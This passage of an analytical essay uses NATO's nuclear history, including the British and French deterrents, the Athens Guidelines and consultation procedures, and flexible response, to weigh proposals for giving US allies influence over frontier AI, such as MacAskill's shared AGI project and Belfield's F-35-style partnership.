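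Second centres deter only if the adversary believes in them, and the evidence that adversaries do is mixed. Soviet commentators warned that any use of the French force would bring massive retaliation, which Hoell reads as a grudging admission that it mattered. But Moscow may have aimed those warnings at the French public. Some Russian strategists have dismissed the British force as subordinate to the Americans, while others have recently concluded that they may have underestimated it.

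### What Britain and France gained

British leaders expected nuclear weapons of their own to bring influence in Washington as well as protection. Churchill told Parliament that Britain could not have much influence over American policy "while we are largely dependent, as we are today, upon their protection". Harold Macmillan, his defence minister, said in 1955 that leaving deterrence to the Americans "surrenders our power to influence American policy". Both men were defending an expensive programme, so their statements are better evidence of what they hoped for than of what Britain got.

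Later events partly support them. The United States ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, despite wartime promises, and the British government started its own weapons programme in January 1947. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and had nuclear bombers in service by 1955. After Britain had shown that it could manage without American help, the United States resumed full cooperation under a 1958 agreement, sharing knowledge that spared Britain some of its own testing.

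But technical help does not give an ally a say in American policy, and it made Britain dependent again. In 1960 Britain gave up its own ballistic missile and joined an American programme called Skybolt. President Kennedy's administration hoped that Britain would eventually give up nuclear weapons, and cancelling Skybolt in late 1962 gave Kennedy a chance to bring that about. He sold Britain Polaris missiles instead, largely because his officials feared that a refusal would bring down Macmillan, by then prime minister. Macmillan committed the missiles to NATO but kept the right to withdraw them when supreme national interests were at stake. Britain's arsenal put Macmillan in a position to ask for Polaris, but his weakness at home helped him get it at least as much.

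France got more independence but less American help. In 1958 de Gaulle proposed that the United States, Britain and France make joint decisions on world security, including the use of nuclear weapons, and Washington refused. France tested its first bomb in 1960. Kennedy later offered Polaris on the British terms, but France had neither submarines to carry the missiles nor warheads to fit them. De Gaulle also doubted that France could withdraw its missiles from a joint force during a nuclear war, and he turned the offer down. The United States then denied France its Pershing missile because of the French nuclear programme. American policy softened only under President Nixon, and in 1974 NATO's members formally acknowledged that the British and French forces strengthened deterrence.

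Robert McNamara told the allies in 1962 that weak independent forces were "expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He was right about the first two. By the time Britain's first Polaris submarine went to sea in 1968, Soviet missile defences were already limiting what it could hit. The Chevaline upgrade took 15 years and cost £1 billion. Britain has budgeted £15 billion for its warhead programme between 2024 and 2029. An ally may also have to defy its protector to build its own weapons. When South Korea tried in the 1970s, Washington threatened to end the alliance. Hoell thinks second centres are becoming more important, but considers stronger American protection the least bad option for the allies.

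An ally's own bomb gives it positive control over that bomb but no negative control over American ones. If a president had started a nuclear war in 1965, Britain's bombers could not have stopped it. De Gaulle hoped the French arsenal could instead draw a hesitant United States into a war if France used its weapons first, and he called it "the starter" for that reason. Nobody has tested that idea, and some of his ministers rejected it.

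### Buying a share of the project

The first AI version of this view would make allies part-owners of AGI, much as the Multilateral Force would have made them part-owners of a missile fleet. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out an unusually concrete plan modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. He warns that many of its specifics are probably wrong.

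Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, so that China is more likely to join later. France, Italy, Belgium and Turkey are not founders either and would have to join on lesser terms, though the last three are among the five countries long known to host American nuclear bombs.

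Members would stop training frontier models on their own. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for much larger training runs than would otherwise happen. MacAskill divides the ownership as follows:

- United States: 52%
- the other eight founders together: 15%
- countries that agree not to train frontier models: 10%
- later members, including companies, that choose to invest: 23%

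Votes are allocated by ownership share, except that companies get none. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks the plan would otherwise not be politically feasible. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what principles to train it to follow. These decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

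The allies' power comes almost entirely from the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. That means six of the nine, so any four allied founders, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, could block a deployment that the United States wanted, but three could not. On votes alone, all eight allied founders together would be far short of the third needed to block anything.

MacAskill's own draft treaty, in an appendix, omits this requirement. The omission may be an oversight, but it would change who controls the project. If companies bought the entire 23% and only the remaining shares carried votes, the United States would hold 52 of 77 voting shares, or about 68%, and could make every major decision alone.

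Votes also give allies little power if the host country can seize the machines, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of six founders. These measures are weakest once a model is running, because the chips then hold it in usable form. An American government trying to take over the project would presumably try to disable the kill switches first.

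Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership that would require much less of Washington. It would bring together the US government, allied democracies in Europe, Asia and the Commonwealth, and the leading AI and chip companies. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and allies help fund. Allies that contribute more get more of the technology and receive their aircraft sooner.

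Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by funding. All three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to decide and the other members to be notified or consulted. This would put the allies at "informed" or "heard" on the five-level scale. Their influence would come from what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". They could object, and if Washington ignored them too often, they could leave and withdraw their contributions.

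How much an ally gains from the right to leave depends on what it can still withhold. The Netherlands could stop supplying the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which are essential for making the most advanced chips, but a data centre that already has its chips would keep running. An ally that contributed mainly money would lose most of its bargaining power once it had paid.

Under one option in Belfield's plan, the project could transfer a trained model to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, with monitoring to prevent copying and dangerous modifications. An ally would then have a working model on its own soil, and would be much harder to cut off than a customer using a model in an American data centre.

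### Would Washington give up control?

Neither plan would require the United States to hand over a controlling share. But MacAskill's founders' rule would require a larger concession than Washington was willing to make over the Multilateral Force, where a veto would not have affected the main American arsenal. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would have no frontier project outside the shared one, so Washington would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

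MacAskill and Belfield both reply that the United States needs its allies, which have money, researchers, energy and most of the chip supply chain. MacAskill suggests that, if excluded, allies might withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival programme, and he advises them to form a coalition before they approach Washington. He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would keep control of most decisions.

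The offer of money is probably the weakest of these. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the computing for a frontier training run in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought the largest companies could perhaps afford this, and that governments would probably become necessary only at around a trillion. Chips give allies more leverage, but some of the countries that make them are badly placed to use it. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could take America's place.

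MacAskill also replies that governments will behave differently if they believe AGI is close. Countries that expected to lose all their power would make threats that now seem absurd, and Washington would make larger concessions to avoid them. But a president who believed that AGI would decide who dominates the world would also be much less willing to let four allies block its use. Washington seems more likely to accept something like Belfield's version. Allies would then pay for the level of voice that proponents of the first view hope to get from a committee, though they would also get better access to the models.

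### A European capability

If Washington will not share control, allies can try to build their own capability. In *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence*, the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS, 2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States. This applies especially to advanced models, which they need to coordinate operations across every domain of war. ICDS wants them to build "an entire European AI ecosystem".

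Part of its argument would apply even if the Americans never cut off an ally's access. NATO's members had largely converged on principles for the responsible military use of AI, and Europeans assumed that the American systems they bought would follow them. The second Trump administration has since set many of those concerns aside and put speed first in its competition with China. So a European army could have full access to American AI and still object to how Americans had designed it.

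Europeans already depend heavily on American systems. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington decides which NATO allies can use the most cyber-capable models. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, said Europe has no viable alternative to battlefield AI from the American company Palantir, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. Common software can also create dependence. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, warns that whoever sets NATO's standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

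The most ambitious proposal is a rival frontier project, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker. Belfield describes one combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He treats it as a second-best option that would mainly give the allies more leverage in negotiations with Washington.

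A less ambitious proposal in Lawfare is for European governments to fund shared computing, good datasets and training for the people who build models, without trying to match the American companies. Its example is Singapore, whose state-backed SEA-LION programme adapts openly available models instead of trying to compete at the frontier.

### How close to the frontier is close enough?

Europe is far behind in AI. It hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing, according to Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*. Grimm notes in *Getting frontier access* that Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral, performs worse than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano and costs fourteen times as much. Grimm therefore opposes rules that would make governments buy European AI, and doubts that the extra revenue would close the gap.

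Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) says that fully sovereign European technology infrastructure would be hugely expensive and take years, perhaps decades. Calcara and Bosticco (2025) think that it is increasingly difficult for Europeans to compete in every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and that they should concentrate on the layers where they can create the most value.

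Supporters of European AI can reply that it does not have to be the best. Barczentewicz's *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* argues that cheaper, weaker models can already do a lot of large-scale, repetitive work. If Europeans run those models on computers they control, other countries have less leverage over Europe. Barczentewicz also thinks that Europe could build plenty of computing capacity if it overcame the legal and political obstacles.

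Others object to what Europe would have to give up to rely on American models. Some commentators want Europe to secure access to these models by offering cheap energy and fast permits for data centres, or by building the models into its factories. The economist Cristina Caffarra attacks both ideas. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she complains that the first asks Europe to give up almost anything for access, and in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she calls the second a recipe for further capture. Her objection has force, since a factory that depends on one supplier's model is in a poor position to bargain, but it does not make European models any better.

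The British and French precedent is least helpful for judging how good an ally's own AI model must be. A nuclear deterrent only has to be able to do enough damage, so one British submarine that could destroy Moscow was a serious threat however many missiles the Americans had. Whether an AI model is good enough often depends on what other models can do. A European model two years behind the frontier might keep a ministry or a supply depot running after an American cut-off, but it might fail to protect the same ministry from a hacker with a newer model. Chevaline, Britain's upgrade to its Polaris missiles, took 15 years to catch up with Soviet defences, which would be too slow for any AI programme.

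An ally that tried to build its own model could still benefit before the model reached the frontier. Britain got its 1958 agreement by showing competence, without matching the American arsenal. Competence does not guarantee help, however, since Washington withheld it from France for years after the first French nuclear test. A country that can train large models is also better able to judge the ones it is offered.

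Even a good European model would mainly protect against abandonment. It would give Europe no way to stop an American company from deploying something dangerous, and an accident with an American model could harm Europeans whether or not they had one of their own.

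## Would Washington consult in a crisis? The Athens Guidelines and their procedures

An ally without its own nuclear weapons or AI relies on its protector to consult it before acting. In May 1962, NATO ministers meeting in Athens agreed for the first time on when the nuclear powers would consult their allies.

Until then, nobody was sure who could authorise a nuclear strike on NATO's behalf. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, some believed that American commanders already had permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked them. Others thought the decision belonged to the North Atlantic Council. General Adolf Heusinger, head of the West German armed forces, said in 1960 that the Council would have to be unanimous before the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), always an American officer, could act. In May 1961 the United States invited its allies to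 suggest a system of control, and mentioned general guidelines on nuclear use as one possibility.

### Three kinds of attack

The Athens Guidelines made a different promise for each of three kinds of Soviet attack:

1. A nuclear attack. NATO would reply with nuclear weapons on a scale that fitted the circumstances. Ministers accepted that the chances to consult would be "extremely limited".
2. A full-scale conventional attack that marked the start of general war. NATO would use nuclear weapons if necessary, and ministers "anticipated" that consultation would take place.
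3. A smaller or more ambiguous attack that NATO's conventional forces could not hold. Here governments promised to consult one another in the Council first, before anyone decided on a nuclear strike.

The American promise to consult was firmest for limited conflicts. If Soviet troops had seized West Berlin, governments might have had days to talk, and a hasty nuclear strike could have turned a local crisis into a general war. After a surprise nuclear attack, NATO could have lost its nuclear weapons during a few hours of talks. The Americans told their allies plainly that they would not consider consulting in such a case, and the allies accepted this. Washington also agreed in 1962 to consult the Council before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, again if time permitted.

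For years the public could read only the strongest of the three promises, the one covering lesser attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Consultation on First Use* (1984) reprints a summary of NATO's rules that two Senate staff members wrote in 1973. Censors had deleted the summary's passages on consultation after a nuclear attack or a full-scale conventional one.

### "Time and circumstances permitting"

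American officials had made consultation conditional long before Athens. John Foster Dulles, then secretary of state, warned the Council in 1954 that methods of consultation must not "themselves stand in the way of our security". Under a 1956 presidential policy, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy*, the United States should consult appropriate allies "if time permits" and if nobody had attacked the United States or its forces. At Athens the allies accepted a version of that condition, "time and circumstances permitting", in a NATO agreement.

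The North Atlantic Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee on Nuclear Weapons in the Atlantic Alliance* (1985) concluded that the condition attached to the promise of consultation made consultation "not mandatory". It added that the chain of command did not require any NATO consultation before the release of nuclear weapons. The report is often called a US Senate report because the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee had it printed, but the Assembly brought together members of NATO countries' parliaments.

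Senate staff members wrote in 1973 that the president was "bound to consult if time and circumstances permit". Under this wording, he had a duty to consult when the conditions held, but he would also have judged whether they held, and no ally could have overruled him. An ally could at least have argued about time, by pointing out that there had been a day to spare. "Circumstances" was much vaguer, and could have covered a broken telephone line or a president's wish for secrecy.

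The condition became a problem for Belgium within months. The United States, Britain and France were planning military operations to keep open the routes to West Berlin, and offered to consult the Council before carrying them out, "time permitting". According to a Council record from NATO (1962), the Belgian representative noted that the three powers kept responsibility for operations as large as a division supporting the first probes, and possibly fighter action in the air corridors, which he called already considerable. A small ally could have been at war before anyone consulted it about nuclear weapons.

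### The questionnaire

Ministers at Athens had agreed when to consult but said nothing about how. SACEUR would presumably ask for permission to use nuclear weapons, but it was unclear whom he should ask, who would collect the replies, or whether governments would vote.

NATO's commanders had their own ideas about how consultation would work. Lauris Norstad, SACEUR at the time of Athens, thought that the Council would decide once the president had released the weapons to him. He later suggested that he would have spoken to the countries concerned one by one. When asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, his successor, Lyman Lemnitzer, said that he put them on the secretary general's desk and that the secretary general took them from there.

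The new strategy of flexible response made these gaps harder to ignore because it allowed for a few selective nuclear strikes early in a war, when governments might have time to discuss them. In the summer of 1968 Secretary General Brosio had his staff send every government a questionnaire. They asked who would take the final decision, who could start consultation, and whether the nuclear power would tell the others what it had decided. They also asked whether the allies should seek a "convergency of judgment" on the timing, place, type and number of weapons.

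Smaller allies welcomed the exercise. Rogers (1969), in *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue*, told President Nixon that they wanted greater certainty of having a voice in decisions that affected them, and concrete progress to show their parliaments and voters. They could also point to the NPG's charter, which listed procedures for using nuclear weapons among its subjects.

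The United States deliberately did not answer the questionnaire. When the NPG ambassadors discussed the replies in December 1968, all except the American found "substantial agreement" that governments should be able to give their views on any proposed use of nuclear weapons. Governments would do so in the Council or in the Defence Planning Committee, which included every ally except France, and the secretary general would pass the outcome to the nuclear powers. On the five-level scale, they were asking only to be heard, since they did not seek unanimity and left the final decision with the nuclear power.

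Canadian and British representatives suggested a much stronger rule, under which the Council or the committee could veto the use of the weapons after the president had released them. American officials replied that this would "seriously undermine the nuclear deterrent", because NATO would be unable to act if communications failed or the Council could not meet. They also argued that an enemy must never think it could paralyse the alliance by destroying "a single mechanism or channel of consultation".

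American officials privately discussed much looser arrangements. SACEUR might approach Washington informally, without the other allies knowing that he was considering using nuclear weapons. Even after he made a formal request, the United States would not have to consult NATO until it had tentatively decided to say yes.

NATO had defined consultation quite differently in 1956. *NATO Politico-Military Consultation*, a study by a US Army colonel (Kennedy 1984), quotes at length from a report the Council approved that year. The report described consultation as "the discussion of problems collectively, in the early stages of policy formation", before governments fixed their positions. By that standard, the American proposals hardly counted as consultation.

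### What Washington conceded

In February 1969 Brosio told Melvin Laird, the new American defence secretary, that NATO needed to agree in advance on a plausible procedure to show that even the smallest countries would "have a chance to be heard". Laird answered that detailed procedures would threaten to paralyse the decision-maker, meaning the United States.

Other American officials thought refusing everything would be politically damaging. Rogers passed on a warning from Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, that "dragging our feet" could create a fairly major dispute by the NPG's meeting in May. Cleveland thought accepting some general principles could "defuse the issue for some time to come". In July Nixon approved a revised American position. The White House's *Your Memorandum on NATO Consultation for Release of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) told Laird to urge the other members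 to accept it, but to avoid any "peremptory rejection of further discussion".

That year NATO agreed general guidelines on how to consult, separate from the provisional guidelines on first use. This was a real concession, because Washington had at first refused to answer the questions at all. But Cleveland's phrase suggests that some officials mainly wanted to quiet the allies, and the president could still decide that there was no time to consult.

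The allies had won another concession in April 1968. West Germany had insisted that host countries should have a "special influence" on nuclear decisions, and the NPG, meeting in The Hague, agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were:

- the country on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons
- the country that provided the warheads
- the country that provided or manned the aircraft, missiles or guns that would deliver them

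If a Belgian aircraft had taken off from Belgium to drop an American bomb on Soviet troops in West Germany, the views of Belgium, West Germany and the United States would all have carried special weight, while Denmark would have had only an ordinary say. Nobody defined how much extra weight this meant. Because special weight also went to whichever country supplied the warheads, Washington's view always received it when the weapons were American.

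Still, host countries had gained some influence since 1960, when Norway asked for a guarantee that no allied commander would use atomic weapons against targets on Norwegian territory without its approval. Norstad would promise only that commanders would seek approval "to the maximum practicable extent". According to the Federation of American Scientists, West German officials later claimed that the consultations amounted to an effective veto. They did not want a formal veto, in case the Soviet Union tried to blackmail them into using it. Some host countries also had separate bilateral agreements with Washington about weapons on their soil.

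### How a request would have travelled

By the early 1980s the practice was fairly settled, though official accounts differed on details. General Bernard Rogers, who was then SACEUR, described the military part to the US Senate in 1982, and a British government paper of 1983 describes the political part. Put together, they give this sequence for a war in which NATO's conventional defence was failing:

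1. SACEUR sends an "early notification", so that political leaders start thinking about giving permission.
2. He sends a warning message, known as a Whiskey message, saying that a request will probably follow soon.
3. He sends the request itself, a Romeo message. It goes to NATO headquarters, to all the allied defence ministers and to the two nuclear powers at the same time.
4. Allied governments give their views, normally through their ambassadors in the Defence Planning Committee. The Military Committee, made up of senior officers from the member countries, may advise, but each officer gives only his own country's position.
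5. The secretary general passes these views to Washington and London, if time permits. Meanwhile the British prime minister consults the president and the West German chancellor directly.
6. The president decides on American weapons, and the prime minister on British ones. They tell SACEUR, the allied governments and the Council.

Even after nuclear weapons were released to him, SACEUR had some discretion over using them, according to the 1973 Senate staff summary. No NATO body could order him to use them, and he could not use them as a NATO commander without consulting the allies.

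But the same general also commanded American forces in Europe, so the president could order him to fire American weapons whatever NATO thought. When a senator suggested to General Rogers that a direct line to the White House was the only reality, he replied, "That's a myth." His testimony is good evidence of what he expected, but it cannot show that a president would have kept to the sequence once Soviet tanks were moving quickly.

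### What the exercises showed

NATO practised these steps in large exercises in which headquarters and ministries acted out a war. In WINTEX-75, SACEUR and his counterpart for the Atlantic sent the Defence Planning Committee a handful of warnings and requests. The Military Committee gave its views, the ambassadors debated, and the secretary general passed on the result. In London, a mock cabinet read the messages and instructed the British ambassador. So the sequence could work, at least in an exercise that everyone knew was coming.

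The process was slow, however. American officials worried about how long messages took to reach the committee and the capitals, and this was one reason for sending a warning before the request. The Federation of American Scientists cites a chart in a 1976 US Army manual that showed about 24 hours between a request from a corps in the field and the order reaching the unit that would fire. It also reports that, during an exercise that year, troops told a congressional staff member that their requests took 12 to 14 hours. He said that the Soviets, who were listening in, had embarrassed NATO by announcing the approval two hours before the troops received it.

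Neither figure isolates the time allied governments needed. A Pentagon official said the delay depended almost entirely on how long leaders took to decide, and that planners were guessing how long a president would take.

General Rogers, NATO's commander, expected to ask for nuclear weapons within a few days of a Soviet invasion, and the Federation argued that at least a few days of warning would come first. On that timetable, governments would have had time to spend a day consulting, even in a large conventional war. The Federation had a reason to overestimate the time available, because it wanted a committee of Congress to have a veto over first use and needed to show there would be time for one. But its argument relies mostly on Rogers's estimates.

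Politicians often did not take part in the exercises, which was a bigger problem than time pressure. After WINTEX-75 the West German ambassador complained that his government had sent senior people and others had not, which made him doubt the value of the exercise. An American review of WINTEX-77 criticised players for skipping the "weighty decisions involved in getting 15 nations simultaneously to go to war". NATO's Able Archer 83, which rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war, did not include the alliance's political authorities.

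These exercises mainly trained people to produce an order and carry it out. In a 1968 exercise, according to one participant, staff officers tried to make the military situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve the request. Officers standing in for a prime minister had little reason to refuse, and a refusal would have spoiled the rest of the exercise. The alliance therefore learned very little about how an elected government would have responded, though it learned a good deal about its telephone and telex lines.

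### Cuba, 1962

Two real events tested American habits of consultation more severely. The first came five months after Athens, when American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October 1962, discussed what to do with a small group of advisers for six days, and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Britain had about a day's notice, and most other allies heard only hours before the announcement. *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes consultation in NATO as "notable by its absence".

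Kennedy did not break the Athens promise, because it concerned the use of nuclear weapons and he used none. But he ignored the principles NATO had adopted in 1956, under which members should not fix policies that significantly affected the alliance without consulting first, unless consultation was "obviously and demonstrably impossible". Six days was long enough to consult. Kennedy's defenders have a serious argument that a leak from one of the fourteen other governments would have warned Moscow before he was ready. By that argument, though, an ally could be shut out to keep a secret even when there was plenty of time.

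The allies had a great deal at stake, since the Soviet Union could have answered the blockade by moving against West Berlin. On 23 October, the day after Kennedy's speech, the Council met privately and discussed that danger. NATO (1962) records the military's answers to Canada's questions about using nuclear weapons selectively in a fight over Berlin. One plan was a demonstration explosion with no target, visible from the ground and doing as little damage as possible. Another was an air burst over a military target away from towns. The military assured the Canadians that SACEUR would direct any such use himself, and only after a specific political decision at the time.

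The Council also learned that approving naval plans for Berlin would not automatically give commanders permission to use nuclear weapons at sea. Allies could thus get careful answers about hypothetical nuclear strikes while having no part in the American decision that made such strikes more likely. Kennedy ended the crisis partly with a secret assurance that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey, without first asking the Turkish government.

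### The promise to Moscow, 1973

In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. It committed the two governments to "immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other" if relations ever seemed to involve the risk of nuclear conflict. Washington had discussed the text with Britain but not with all its other allies.

Some allies concluded that the Americans now ranked consultation with Moscow above consultation with NATO. They already distrusted the superpowers' arms talks, and a Defense Department history records their worry that more frequent talks with the Soviets meant Washington wanted to separate its own defence from Europe's. Georg Leber, the West German defence minister, said many German officials read the new agreement as obliging the nuclear powers to consult each other before using nuclear weapons. If so, he thought,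 it seemed to undermine flexible response, which depended on NATO's willingness to use them first.

American officials answered that the agreement did not forbid the use of nuclear weapons, that the Athens Guidelines still stood, and that the agreement would not bind anybody once a war had begun. They also promised to stay in close contact with the allies during any talks with Moscow. These replies were reasonable, and they reduce the agreement's importance in a war. They do less to answer the complaint about a crisis short of war, when the president would have been talking to the Soviet leader while the allies waited for news. Washington had promised Moscow immediate consultation in such a crisis, but it had promised to consult its allies only if time and circumstances allowed.

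### A collective view

By May 1974 the American position on consulting within NATO had hardly moved. That month Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told the other NPG ambassadors that trying to form a collective view on using nuclear weapons could impede the process, and that consultation "does not have as an objective the development of a collective view". *No Annihilation Without Representation* calls him defence secretary, but James Schlesinger still held that post in October, as the State Department's *Telegram 229458 From the Department of State* (1974) shows.

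A month later, the NPG's ministers presented consultation more warmly in public. Their NATO communiqué described the group as the main way for governments to develop "procedures for effective consultation and decision-making".

Rumsfeld's statement matters because the American position let each ally give its own view but made a collective view less likely, and a collective view would have been the allies' best source of pressure. A president could easily set aside fourteen separate opinions, some for a strike and some against, but would have found it much harder to reject a single recommendation from the whole Council, even though the allies had no veto.

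### The case for leaving it vague

American officials had good reasons for resisting fixed procedures. NATO was trying to deter a Soviet attack by showing that it might use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war. If the rules had required a Council meeting first, Soviet planners could have tried to prevent it by cutting communications, bombing the headquarters or frightening one government into delay. Rogers worried that Washington would discover in a real crisis that the Council "had been paralyzed", when it could have reached the same governments by other means. Nobody could foresee how a war would start, and a procedure that suited a slow crisis over Berlin might have been disastrous in a fast one.

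An enemy could also have watched the consultation and taken it as a warning. In February 1983 Soviet intelligence headquarters told some of its foreign stations to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and its instructions described NATO's nuclear consultations in some detail. NATO faced the same problem when it considered what to tell the enemy about a first strike, because a message beforehand might persuade Soviet leaders to stop or prompt them to strike before NATO did. The allies began studying this in 1974 and had still not settled on a procedure after an exercise in 1983.

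Those Soviet instructions also weaken the American case, because they described NATO's procedure mostly accurately. Vagueness had hidden little from Moscow but left allied governments unsure of their own role. The Pentagon used a similar argument against the congressional veto that the Federation of American Scientists proposed, saying that another required step would threaten NATO's ability to deter an attack. The Federation replied that the same reasoning would count against restraints already in place, including electronic locks on the weapons and Britain's claim to a veto over firings from its territory.

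The American argument is strongest against a veto, or against making one committee the only permitted channel. It is weak against a simple duty to tell every government about a request by whatever route still works, because an enemy could not block that by destroying a single building. General Rogers described almost exactly that practice in 1982, apparently without damage to deterrence. The argument is weaker still as a defence of letting SACEUR and Washington discuss nuclear use without the allies' knowledge.

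Governments had another motive for vagueness besides deterrence. *No Annihilation Without Representation* finds that they avoided the subject because detailed negotiation would have exposed their divisions. They chose unity in peacetime, at the risk of chaos if they ever had to authorise a nuclear strike.

Practical need might have led a president to consult even when the guidelines did not require it. President Eisenhower thought the United States could not entirely ignore British views if Britain was to fight beside it in a war that broke out "in, so to speak, normal fashion", but he said the Americans would have to act at once after an attack like Pearl Harbor. A president fighting in Germany would have needed allied troops, airfields and pilots, and the Federation argued that he would have had more to lose than to gain by using nuclear weapons over European objections.

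Allies who sought a similar promise about American AI would need to settle who judges whether there is time to consult, and whether secrecy is a good enough reason not to. They would also have to ask what Washington would need from them in a crisis, because a president who could order a model deployed from a data centre in Virginia, without an allied airfield or pilot, would have less reason to consult them.

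## Did allies shape the rules for nuclear use? Flexible response and the 1969 guidelines

Allies could not be sure that a president would consult them in a war, but in peacetime they could bargain over what NATO planned to do in one. From 1961 to 1967 they argued with the United States over the strategy of flexible response, and in 1968 and 1969 they negotiated NATO's first guidelines on starting to use nuclear weapons. Both negotiations test the third level of voice, shaping rules in advance. American officials wrote down much of what they wanted before the bargaining finished, so historians can compare it with the results.

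### What McNamara wanted

From 1957 NATO planned to use nuclear weapons "from the outset" of a general war, a strategy usually called massive retaliation. NATO could handle raids and border incidents with conventional forces, but if the Soviet Union widened or prolonged an incident, NATO would use every weapon it had. *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*, an official history by Pedlow, the head of the historical office at NATO's military headquarters, quotes the principle that in no case did NATO have a concept of limited war with the Soviets. The Dutch ambassador found that too categorical. According to NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/2(Revised)* (1957), the Council approved the strategy but let any government ask for changes later.

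In late 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Western powers give up their position in West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. If Soviet troops had blocked the roads to the city, a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union would have been far out of proportion and probably suicidal. In April 1961 President Kennedy's National Security Council directed that the United States should urge NATO to prepare first for "the more likely contingencies", meaning anything short of a nuclear attack or a massive conventional one. The Council hoped to do this by reinterpreting the existing strategy and would seek a new one only if necessary.

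In December 1961 McNamara called on NATO's ministers to adopt flexible response. At Athens in May 1962 he warned them that if NATO used even a few tactical nuclear weapons it should expect a nuclear reply, with consequences for Europe "most painful to contemplate". That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, he told them its lesson: "Non-nuclear forces were our sword, our nuclear forces were our shield." He wanted strong conventional forces stationed close to the border, so that NATO could defeat a smaller attack without nuclear weapons.

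### Why the allies resisted

West German officials found a long conventional war little more attractive than a nuclear one, because their country would have been the battlefield in either case. *The Development of NATO's Nuclear Strategy* (1995) quotes a briefing note they prepared in June 1963 for Kennedy's visit, in which they wrote that a conventional war would be just as deadly for the Federal Republic.

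Allies also feared a nuclear war that stayed in Europe. Rogers explained to President Nixon in January 1969 that tactical nuclear weapons would do most of their damage in Europe, while a strategic exchange would mainly hit the United States and the Soviet Union. A president might therefore have accepted a "limited" nuclear war that a West German chancellor would have expected to destroy his country.

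Most allies wanted NATO to threaten nuclear use early, so that Soviet leaders would have to reckon with the main American arsenal from the first days of a war. The early nuclear explosions would probably have been in Germany, but European governments accepted that risk because they expected the threat to prevent war. American officials kept asking what NATO would do if the threat failed.

Each side also had a motive it mentioned less often. Flexible response gave Americans a better chance of keeping a European war away from their own cities, and relying on early nuclear use spared Europeans the cost of larger armies. Rogers told Nixon that most allies would not accept conventional forces on the scale Washington wanted. Britain was the most outspoken of them, partly because of its budget.

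The Americans had the better argument over Berlin, where few people would have believed a threat of general war. The European argument was stronger for a full invasion, because a Soviet government that expected NATO to fight conventionally for a long time might have concluded that it could win before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

### How France blocked the change

France objected most strongly. According to Rogers, French strategists wanted to answer any attack, limited or major, with an immediate strategic nuclear strike. President de Gaulle already believed that no American president would "exchange Chicago for Lyon", and a strategy that delayed nuclear use was unlikely to reassure him.

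Because NATO worked by consensus, one determined government could stop a new strategy. In 1963 the Military Committee drafted one that called for conventional defence first, then rapid escalation to tactical nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, then gradual use of strategic ones. Pedlow writes that France could not have accepted the draft even with reservations. Several other governments disliked parts of it too, so French opposition may have spared them an open quarrel with Washington. NATO dropped the draft that autumn. Kennedy was assassinated in November, and the Johnson administration became preoccupied with Vietnam.

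France's veto kept the old strategy officially in place, but by then NATO had stopped relying on it for a crisis over Berlin, which seemed the most likely one. During the Berlin crisis the alliance had prepared a series of contingency plans, from ground operations with one to four divisions up to firing a few low-yield nuclear weapons to show determination. Pedlow concludes that for Berlin, at least, flexible response was "already a reality by 1962".

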